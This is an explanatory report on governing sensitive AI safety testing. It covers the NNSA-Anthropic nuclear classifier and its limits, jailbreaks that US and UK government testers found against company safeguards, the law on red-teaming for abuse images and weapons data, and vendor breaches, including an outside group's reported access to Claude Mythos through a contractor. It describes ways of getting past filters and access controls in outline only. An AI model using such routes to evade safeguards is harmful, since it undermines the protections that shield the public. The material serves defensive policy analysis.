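The Axios article *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first reported the arrangement in November 2024. NNSA staff had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed the pilot was the first use of a leading AI model in a Top Secret environment.

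Placing Claude there let NNSA staff ask questions they could never send to a public chatbot, and kept both the questions and the answers on a government-approved system. Anthropic's uncleared employees didn't need to see either.

It is less clear whether the testers could type in actual weapon designs. "Top Secret" describes how much damage a leak would do, while restricted data is defined by its subject and has its own rules. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud system authorized across its sites to process Secret/Restricted Data. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, an NNSA spokesperson called this type of classified data "unique to our mission". The system that hosted Claude in 2024 may have had a narrower authorization, or the testers may have kept their questions general.

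The testing lasted about a year. Anthropic did not publish the findings, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Claude ever alarmed the NNSA's specialists. Secrecy also makes failures harder to fix, because engineers usually read the conversation to find out why a model failed a test, and engineers without clearance can't read a classified one.

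### What the NNSA could give Anthropic

The NNSA solved this by writing a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency drew on its red-teaming to choose the indicators, but wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic staff could receive.

Such a list is still sensitive, since it shows which subjects worry weapons specialists. Anthropic described its purpose publicly without printing it.

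Anthropic used the indicators to build a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign. It then needed subject experts to check the labels. The NNSA couldn't share its classified conversations, and Anthropic didn't want to share its customers'. So the NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate synthetic ones. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 synthetic prompts.

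Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the process.

This arrangement compartmentalized information between the two organisations. The NNSA didn't need to see users' conversations to judge the labels, and Anthropic could build a filter for a subject without knowing why it was dangerous.

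Each verdict still reveals some information about the secrets. A single yes or no reveals very little, but 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. If a company sent prompts that differed by one technical detail at a time, the verdicts could show which detail mattered. This danger is reduced because the NNSA judged whether a prompt was concerning, not whether anything in it was correct, and because Anthropic started from examples that the agency had chosen to release. An agency doing this with many companies should still limit the number of rounds and look at the prompts as a set before answering.

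### How 94.8% and 96% fit together

In the synthetic test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the benign prompts. Anthropic also reported an accuracy of 96% (96.2% before rounding). This figure is higher because it also counts the benign prompts.

The two figures also reveal roughly how many prompts were harmful. If h is the harmful share, the classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, so

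1 − 0.052h = 0.962

and h is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful prompts and 80 benign ones, with 11 or 12 harmful prompts missed. The direction of the mistakes is easy to get wrong. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% as benign conversations that the classifier had called harmful, then corrected the story.

### What a small synthetic test can't show

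Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. If live traffic included a million conversations on nuclear subjects, 100 of them dangerous, that classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 benign ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

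The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless discussion of the news. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms, but Anthropic didn't say how many there were.

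The detection rate is also uncertain. With about 220 harmful prompts, random variation alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. Even that range assumes that real attempts resemble the test prompts. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA examples and built the classifier from NNSA indicators, so the test mostly measures how well the classifier learned what the agency chose to share. If the NNSA left a subject off the list because naming it would reveal a secret, both the classifier and the test could miss it.

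Repeated adjustment may also have raised the score, because a classifier usually does better on prompts its developers have already used to improve it. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether the final test used new prompts. Anthropic called the results preliminary.

The best evidence from live use is that the classifier caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This shows that it works outside the test set. But the red-teamers were sending deliberately concerning prompts and had no reason to disguise them, whereas a careful attacker would.

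### Whether Claude has any secrets to give away

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the exercise proves little. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry. According to the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

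Her objection weakens any reassuring result. If NNSA staff questioned Claude for a year and it revealed nothing, it may have had nothing to reveal, and the tests would be little evidence of how well the staff had searched. In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an article for WIRED, Gault (2025) also reported Anthropic's reply that much of its safety work prepares for future risks, and that the classifier is an example.

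Anthropic has the better argument about whether the classifier is worth having. A person or a model can work out secret facts from public ones. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no access to classified designs to design a nuclear weapon from open literature, and they produced a credible design within about three years. A model that reasons well might shorten such work without access to classified information. The classifier is also meant to detect people who are trying to develop a weapon, which is useful even if Claude's answers are nonsense.

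Khlaaf's argument about the evidence is stronger. The findings are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier addresses a danger that the NNSA saw in Claude or one that Anthropic expects later. Any text is also of limited use, because someone with a perfect design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely.

Some AI systems do work with nuclear secrets. NNSA administrator Brandon Williams writes in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that American weapons laboratories are linking supercomputers and AI with classified government datasets, partly to improve warhead designs. Khlaaf's objection doesn't apply to a model trained on those datasets. But the public can't send such a model questions, so the main protection is controlling who can log in.

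### How the US and UK institutes test for biological and chemical risks

Biology has no equivalent of restricted data. Most of the relevant science is in journals, so a company can legally hire its own experts. For Claude Opus 4, Faculty.ai helped Anthropic develop tests on analysing and engineering pathogens. Anthropic also had one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity question several helpful-only versions of the model over two days.

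Governments test for these risks too, mainly through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described what the institutes' staff received.

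| Arrangement | What government staff received | What the company received |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic, nuclear | Claude in a Top Secret environment, synthetic prompts, classifier results | Risk indicators, example prompts, verdicts on labels |
| CAISI, AISI and Anthropic, safeguards against jailbreaks | Models with every level of protection from none to full, safeguard designs, known weaknesses, lists of prohibited requests, live classifier scores | Details of jailbreaks and other weaknesses, advice on evidence and monitoring |
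| AISI and OpenAI, biology | Helpful-only models, unreleased safeguards, internal rules on biological misuse, the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors | More than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports |

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the companies also shared training data, but neither company mentions this in its own account.

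In nuclear testing, the government holds most of the secrets and releases a few to the company, whereas in biological testing the company gives its secrets to the government. An institute's staff may have an unprotected model, the list of requests it should refuse, and a working jailbreak for the protected version at once. Compartmentalization would normally keep these apart, but Anthropic gave them to the same teams so that testers could aim at valuable targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

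The results support giving a small group this much access. Government testers found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. They also found ways to disguise harmful requests from its filters. Anthropic reports no comparable attack on the nuclear classifier, so the classifier may have similar weaknesses.

OpenAI worked with AISI from May to August 2025, meeting about once a week. During testing, it switched off some protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could examine one part at a time. OpenAI reported that, by the end, AISI thought finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one. OpenAI chose what to include in that account, but it also disclosed that the testers had found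 more than a dozen problems.

A break-in at either institute could expose flaws in several companies' models at once. Anthropic calls the testers "trusted", but neither company describes how the institutes vet their staff, where they store the jailbreaks or when they delete them.

### Whether anyone has copied the nuclear arrangement

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and called the partnership a possible blueprint for any developer working with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. It is unclear whether any have. A company might use the indicators without announcing it, especially if publicity would help people avoid the filter.

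The closest parallel is in cybersecurity. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme to test advanced models before release, with classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA) (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to set up the benchmarks and decide which models were capable enough to include (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Here too, government staff can keep the questions secret and tell the company only the result. In August, DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director had not said which companies were taking part (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

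In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration threatened the nuclear partnership. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and on 27 February the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The dispute did not concern the nuclear tests, but an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Those uses included the Livermore laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people and had made Claude available across the lab (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026).

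Relations later partly improved. Poulson writes in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic regained its status as a federal contractor on 12 June. That month, an anonymous official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly secure government computers (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Neither report mentions the NNSA, and it isn't publicly known whether the agency still tests Claude for nuclear risks.

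If Anthropic lost the NNSA's help, it could not hire a private firm to replace the agency, as it could with an ordinary vendor. It could keep running the classifier, but if a stronger model became dangerous in a way that the indicators don't cover, Anthropic's uncleared staff could not check the model's answers against classified information.

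## Material the law bars most people from making or sharing

In the United Kingdom, a tester who gets an image model to produce a sexual picture of a child has probably committed a crime, even if they delete the picture at once and the developer fixes the flaw. Good intentions don't make the material legal, and the same is true of restricted nuclear data in the United States. In November 2025 the British government announced a plan to let authorised testers do this work. Answers about weapons are different, because their legality usually depends on who receives them and why.

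### Why an ordinary test is a crime in Britain

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" (an image that appears to be a photograph) of a child. English courts have held that downloading such an image counts as making one, so prompting a model to produce one almost certainly does too. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing such an image, but not to making one. There is a defence for people who needed to make an image to prevent or investigate crime. A tester could try to use it, but would have to prove it in court after being charged with a child abuse offence.

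The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says developers "can't carry out safety testing". The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" or facing "significant legal risk", which seems more accurate because nobody has tested the crime-prevention defence in this setting. Either way, a cautious company won't run the tests, so it can't find out whether its safeguards work.

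Meanwhile, offenders can test models without limit. The department cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

### Who may test, and under what conditions

Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in April 2026. Section 111 lets a Secretary of State (a senior government minister) make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test technology. Those people may investigate whether someone built or adapted a tool to produce illegal material, or test whether an ordinary product can produce it.

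Besides images of children, the defence can cover other offences listed in the Act, which involve extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made or shared without consent, and possession of guides to abusing children. The last offence matters for chatbots because they produce text. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2025) explained that the government had widened an earlier version of the power to cover tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming techniques.

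One new offence is missing from the list. Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images. A contractor who retrained a general image model to see how easily an offender could turn it into such a tool might break this law. They could argue that they did it to prevent crime, but they couldn't rely on the testing defence unless the government added the offence to the list.

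The Act doesn't limit who may receive authorisation. Ministers have mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which welcomed the plan in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). The Home Office says a minister could also authorise staff in government departments. None of them has said whether a developer's authorisation would extend to its vendor's freelancers. If it covered only the company's employees, a freelancer who typed the same prompt as an employee would still risk prosecution.

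So far, the government has only promised safeguards. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, telling the House of Lords that testing would be subject to "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". But under section 111 the regulations "may" include conditions, so the Act doesn't require any. Ministers can also provide for suspending or withdrawing an authorisation, charging testers fees and fining those who break the conditions. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they won't vote on individual authorisations.

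The government also planned a group of experts to work out the details. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), the group's job includes protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal content and supporting researchers whom the tests may distress. One good way to do all of this would be to have software score each image and then delete it, so that most images would exist for a few seconds and nobody would see them. Someone would still have to look at a sample, because a scoring program that missed abuse images would make an unsafe model appear safe.

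Deletion matters more here than with most attack data because some of the images show real people. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a web page with links to AI models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Testing one of those models could create a new abuse image of a real victim.

### Whether the British provision is in force

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence by regulations. They don't appear to have made those regulations yet, so a developer who ran these tests in early October 2026 probably faced the same legal risk as a year earlier.

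The Act also makes it an offence to make or possess an AI tool built to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August 2026 that offence was not yet in force, and neither was the extension of the law on abuse guides to cover advice on creating images. The government should have the testing defence ready before it brings them into force. Otherwise, a charity that already holds one of these tools for study, and makes no images with it, could be breaking the law as soon as the offence takes effect, unless the crime-prevention defence protects it.

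### The US position

United States federal law has no exemption for testing AI models in its bans on sexual images of children. One law bans possessing, receiving and distributing child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that a viewer can't tell from photographs of a real child. A defendant can sometimes avoid conviction by proving that nobody used a real child to produce the image. This would be hard to prove if the image came from a model trained on billions of internet pictures, and the defence isn't available if the image shows an identifiable child. A separate law covers obscene pictures of children, including drawings, even if the child doesn't exist.

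The courts have not settled how far these laws reach. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on images that only appeared to show children. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, relying on an old Supreme Court decision about private possession. The government appealed. Because the ruling concerns what a person keeps at home, a company testing a model on its own servers could not count on it.

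The federal laws offer a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but it was not designed for systematic testing. Suppose a tester sends 500 prompts to a model whose safeguards fail 1% of the time (an invented figure). The tester would get five illegal images on average, and the chance of getting three or more is about 88%. The defence also covers only possession, not knowingly receiving abuse images, which carries a minimum of five years in prison.

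Text is less restricted because federal child pornography laws cover pictures and video. A red-teamer can generally test whether a chatbot will write a sexual story about a child, though such a story could still break obscenity law. Outlier avoided this legal question by banning all sexual content involving minors, which was its only absolute ban.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, has called on Congress to protect good-faith testers, and the case for doing so is strong. Prosecutors probably wouldn't charge an honest safety team, but employees would still risk prison, and contractors have less reason than employees to expect the company to defend them. Without testing, the developer learns about a failure only after users have made the images.

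An offender could pretend to be a tester, which is a good reason not to exempt everyone who claims good faith. This objection is weaker against the British approach, in which the government chooses the testers beforehand. One could also object that developers can instead check separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and whether it produces ordinary images of children. A model that can't do one of these things is much less likely to produce abuse images. But many commercial models can do both, and their developers need to know whether the safeguard against combining them works, which separate checks can't show.

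In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. It could adopt a similar policy for AI testing without Congress. That would help, but a later administration could withdraw the policy, and it wouldn't bind the states, most of which have their own laws on abuse images.

### When showing someone an answer counts as an export

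Americans can legally possess most weapons-related attack data, though nuclear secrets are the main exception. Legal problems usually arise when a foreign national reads the data. The Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses, including methods of making many chemicals that could be used in weapons. The State Department controls technical data about military items, including chemical warfare agents.

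The Commerce and State Departments both treat showing controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. For people with more than one nationality, Commerce considers the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while State considers every citizenship the person has ever held. Neither department counts permanent residents of the United States as foreigners.

Neither department's controls on technical data apply to published information. Under the Commerce rules, information is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Research results that scientists intend to publish can also be excluded. The State Department has a similar rule for information in the public domain, but an American who helps a foreigner design or make a military item may need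 approval even if they use only public information.

Under the Commerce rules, sending a properly encrypted file abroad is not an export if only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it and the file is not stored in certain countries, including China and Russia. A developer can therefore keep encrypted backups in many foreign data centres, but the rule doesn't help when a foreign rater has to read the file.

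### When information itself can be a crime

US criminal law also bans teaching someone to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to do so, with the intent that the information be used in a violent federal crime. The ban covers teaching a particular person while knowing that they plan such a crime, too. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Congress passed this law in 1999, after a Justice Department report advised that a ban without a requirement of intent or knowledge would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

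An honest developer has neither the intent nor the knowledge this law requires, so it is little threat to ordinary red-teaming. It could apply to a worker who passes answers to a friend planning an attack, or to a manager who learns that a rater is planning one and keeps sending that rater material.

British law is stricter about possession. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it online. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person sympathised with terrorists, and they have used the law against people who had bomb manuals anyone could download. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The main defence is a reasonable excuse, and since 2019 the Act has listed journalism and academic research as examples. Once a defendant produces enough evidence of an excuse, the prosecution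 has to disprove it.

Section 54 of the same Act makes it a crime to give or receive instruction in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A person has a defence if they can show that their purpose had nothing to do with terrorism, which should protect a genuine red-teamer.

| Law | Does the person need a harmful purpose? | Does it exempt published information? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on technical data | No, though criminal penalties require a wilful violation | Yes, with limits |
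| US ban on teaching weapon-making | Yes, or knowledge of the recipient's plans | No |
| UK ban on information useful to terrorists | No, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | No |

So a collection of public facts about explosives could be free of US export controls and still get a British contractor arrested.

### A chemistry project with raters in three countries

Suppose a US developer has a model answer 200 technical questions about toxic chemicals and sends the answers to three chemists for rating. One is a British citizen in London. Another lives in Toronto and has two citizenships, Iranian from birth and Canadian acquired as an adult. The third is an Indian doctoral student in Chicago.

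A lawyer would first ask what the answers contain. General chemistry is rarely controlled, but an answer on producing a listed chemical might fall under the Commerce Department's rules, and one on making a nerve agent under the State Department's. Someone who understands the subject and is a US citizen, or has equivalent status, has to sort the answers before any of the foreign raters see them. Since that person will already have read everything, the developer could also have them rate the most sensitive answers.

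The lawyer would then ask about each rater's nationality. Sending a file to London is an ordinary export to the United Kingdom. Showing it to the student in Chicago is an export to India, unless the student is a permanent resident. The Commerce Department would treat the chemist in Toronto as Canadian, but the State Department would also treat the chemist as Iranian, and US policy is to refuse military exports to Iran. So the chemist might be allowed to rate answers about industrial chemicals but not about nerve agents.

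The developer can't avoid the export rules by advertising only for American citizens. In 2023 guidance, the Justice Department warned employers that export law gives permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum the same access as citizens, so turning them away can be illegal discrimination. It is less clear how far the discrimination law covers freelancers, because it was written for employers.

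The law has an exclusion for published information. If a model's answer repeats a journal article, the developer can point to the article to show that the information is already public. But a model may combine facts from 20 articles into a procedure that nobody has published. No official guidance appears to explain how the exclusion applies to such a procedure, so the cautious course is to treat it as unpublished.

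It is also unclear whether export controls cover wrong answers. The Commerce Department defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, and a recipe that fails is hard to call necessary for any of these. But the developer hired the raters because it didn't know which recipes would fail. A rater's correction of a wrong answer is more likely to be controlled than the answer itself. The London chemist might need a British export licence to send a correction to the United States, although a general licence may cover it.

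If the raters prompted the model, the lawyer would also have to ask who exported the answer. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, the Commerce Department treated the customer, rather than the company renting out the computers, as the exporter of data the customer creates. A developer could argue that a rater who writes the prompt is the customer, but this argument looks weak because the developer supplies the model, pays for the prompt and receives the answer. No court seems to have ruled on it.

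The London chemist's paid red-teaming probably counts as a reasonable excuse under the Terrorism Act. The examples in the Act are not a complete list, and a court would be likely to see the value of the work. But the examples do not include commercial testing, so the chemist should have a contract that describes the task, written instructions and a date for deleting the files. The excuse would be much harder to make if the chemist still had the answers on a laptop a year after the project ended.

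The developer can ask the Commerce Department to classify a technology, or ask the State Department which set of rules applies. It could do this for the subjects it plans to test, but not for answers the model has not yet written. Applying for licences that cover the foreign raters and the whole subject would be slower at the start, but would protect the project better if the model produced something unexpected.

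## What vendors keep: the Mercor breach and the contractor route to Claude Mythos

A vendor may still hold attack data long after a project ends, in places the developer has never checked. In 2025 and 2026, journalists reported security failures at Scale AI, Mercor and an unnamed contractor for Anthropic. Their reports give some idea of what vendors hold and who can access it.

### Scale AI's open documents

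In June 2025 Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents and found that Scale AI had been running client projects from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises the findings. At least seven confidential manuals described weaknesses in Google's chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and included instructions for workers on addressing them. A project for Elon Musk's xAI had 700 prompts for improving a chatbot's conversation.

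Scale AI's files about its own workers may have been more useful to an attacker. Spreadsheets listed private email addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and other files recorded pay disputes and people the company had "mistakenly banned". Someone trying to bribe a red-teamer could use these files to find skilled people with a grievance against the company.

Strangers could also edit some of the documents. Someone who changed a project's instructions could have spoiled the data without stealing anything, and the client would probably have blamed the workers. Ticong mentions no sign that anyone did this.

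Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly. The restriction kept out new readers but couldn't retrieve copies people had already made. Vendors probably like shared links because they can put hundreds of freelancers to work in a day without creating an account for each one.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

The Mercor breach began in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. In late March 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP inserted malicious code into the library to collect passwords and other credentials. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates this to 27 March and reports that the infected versions were available for about 40 minutes. TechInformed, citing the security company Datadog, gives the date as 24 March.

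Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it, along with "thousands" of other companies (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks computer attacks, called Mercor the first organisation to publicly admit being a victim of the campaign.

Much of the other information about the breach comes from the attackers. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The stolen data reportedly consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. Workers' lawyers repeat these figures in court, but the lawsuit doesn't independently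 confirm them. Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing Mercor, explains on its page *Mercor Data Breach* that it took the figures in its complaint from public reporting.

It isn't clear who has the data. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* notes that the evidence points to TeamPCP, although the claims appeared under the Lapsus$ name. Mercor declined to tell TechCrunch whether anyone had accessed or taken customer or contractor data.

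Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. A pause stops a client from sending more material but does not affect material the vendor already holds. OpenAI kept its projects running while it reviewed its proprietary datasets, and said the breach had not affected its users' data, according to Benzinga. Anthropic declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal.

The breach doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor's sales for long. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor's gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June, four months after reaching $1 billion. Mercor might have grown faster without the breach, but the fear of losing customers may not be enough to make a vendor delete old files.

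### How an outside group reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to about 40 organisations, for defensive work. Members of a private Discord group told Bloomberg that they got access the same day, according to Tech Brew (2026).

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account of how the group reached the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access. It worked out where to find the model partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. If this is right, a leak at one vendor helped outsiders get in through another. The information that helped them was routine detail about how a client works, which few companies would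 think to classify as dangerous.

Gizmodo notes that Bloomberg's evidence was an anonymous source, a live demonstration and some screenshots. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model. According to The Decoder, the source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models and had used Mythos only for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. These claims have less support, and people who break into a system have an obvious reason to describe the break-in as harmless.

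Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Early in the investigation, it said it had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Bloomberg reported two weeks after the launch that the group still had access.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The earlier leak calculation supports his point about the number of people. But the reported route went through a contractor rather than any of those companies, so counting approved users would not have accounted for it. Lindner also said, without giving evidence, that China must already have breached the model.

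### Whether weapons-related attack data got out

None of these reports shows that anyone obtained weapons-related attack data. The Scale AI documents that Ticong describes were about ordinary chatbot work. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the Mercor breach exposed some customers' datasets, but doesn't say what they contained. The Discord group reportedly gained access to a model rather than to stored prompts and ratings. Access to a model could be worse than access to that data, but the reports don't say which safeguards were on.

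This is only mildly reassuring. Mercor has recruited participants for a bioweapons planning trial and advertised for biologists to grade answers on sensitive subjects, so it could have held some of this material. The breakdown of the stolen data can't rule that out, because it is rounded to the nearest terabyte and text takes up little space. If an answer with its rating takes five kilobytes, 10,000 of them fill 50 megabytes, about one part in 80,000 of four terabytes.

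The user database may be the more likely source of harm. According to Hausfeld, it reportedly contained CVs and verified contact details. If so, whoever has it can search for virologists and write to them.

### Screenshots of the work

Mercor also makes a separate record of what contractors do on their computers, using a third-party tool called Insightful. According to Mercor's conduct policy, the tool monitors a contractor's desktop during working time and takes a few screenshots each hour. The company says this confirms that contractors did the work themselves and for the hours they claim.

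A vendor with tens of thousands of remote workers has a fraud problem. Insightful's *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling* claims that the company's software prevents up to $9 million a week in false claims at Mercor, partly by detecting devices that move a mouse to fake activity. Insightful is advertising its own product, so the figure may be inflated.

On a weapons project, though, the screenshots would show prompts, answers and ratings. Suppose 20 biologists each work 20 hours a week and the software takes three screenshots an hour. It would collect 1,200 a week, or about 10,000 in two months, which is how long screenshots stay on the dashboard according to Dakic's *How Long Insightful Keeps Your Data*. Even if the developer deleted every prompt from its own system, thousands of screenshots of them could remain at a company it never hired.

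Other monitoring companies keep screenshots for different periods. TeamLogger keeps them for 120 days but lets customers download copies to keep longer, according to Sahil's *How long are screenshots kept on TeamLogger server?*. Time Doctor moves them to cheaper storage after six months and will restore them for a fee. ActivTrak is ending unlimited retention for its remaining older customers as they renew after 1 May 2026, partly because of the risk and liability of storing sensitive data for a long time.

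By late April 2026, workers had filed at least seven proposed class actions against Mercor over the breach. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that plaintiffs accuse the company of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the data with clients. The Hausfeld complaint alleges that the stolen data included screenshots of people's own devices. Such screenshots could show a bank statement or private message that happened to be open.

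Mercor told the newspaper that it "strongly" disputed "the speculative claims in these lawsuits". According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), it also said that it complies with all relevant laws. Insightful advertises on its page that Mercor's AI clients also get "visibility into what workers are doing", which partly supports the allegation about sharing, but it doesn't say there that clients receive the screenshots.

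For weapons work, a vendor could turn screenshots off and pay for the time that the developer's system records. This would give the vendor less protection against people who leave a window open and walk away, but paying for finished tasks instead could reduce that problem.

### What a retention limit has to cover

A contract that tells the vendor to "delete the dataset" would not cover much of this material. The retention limit has to cover the prompts, the model's answers and the ratings, as well as the chat channels and support tickets where workers paste examples to ask for help. It also has to cover the instructions, which show what the client is worried about, and routine details of the client's systems, given what the Discord group reportedly did with them. Backups, screenshots and any copies held by the vendor's subcontractors have to be included too.

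Each extra copy of a file can delay its full deletion. If a vendor deletes a file after 30 days but keeps each nightly backup for 90, the last copy disappears on day 120. A monitoring company might keep a screenshot of the same file even longer. The contract should therefore set a deadline for deleting every copy, wherever it is held, and the vendor would have to choose retention periods that meet it.

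Shorter retention limits reduce what a thief can take. A vendor that receives 1,000 rated answers a week and keeps them for two years has about 104,000 on hand. If it keeps them for four weeks, it has 4,000, or 96% fewer. But the chance of a break-in stays the same, and an intruder who goes unnoticed can copy new answers as they arrive.

Developers rarely publish their contracts with vendors, so outsiders can't tell how common such terms are. Privacy law offers some examples. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data for a client must delete or return the data when the service ends, whichever the client chooses, and delete existing copies unless the law requires it to keep them. The company must also impose the same data-protection duties on its subcontractors. A question about a pathogen usually isn't personal data, so a developer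 would have to write similar terms into its contract with the vendor.

An Illinois law on AI analysis of video interviews is even more specific. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the recording within 30 days and tell everyone who received a copy to delete it too, along with any backups. Bloomberg Law reports that five people have sued Mercor and two other companies under this law, in what appears to be only the second such case in federal court. The law protects job applicants, but its wording about copies and backups would also work well for attack data.

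### What the controls cost

The safest arrangement is for the vendor never to have the material. Workers log in to the developer's own system, write and rate there, and can't download anything. The vendor learns only who worked and for how long, so a breach of the vendor wouldn't expose any answers. The developer has to build and run the system, support hundreds of unfamiliar users, and accept that experts may work more slowly without their own software. This arrangement also doesn't stop a worker from photographing the screen.

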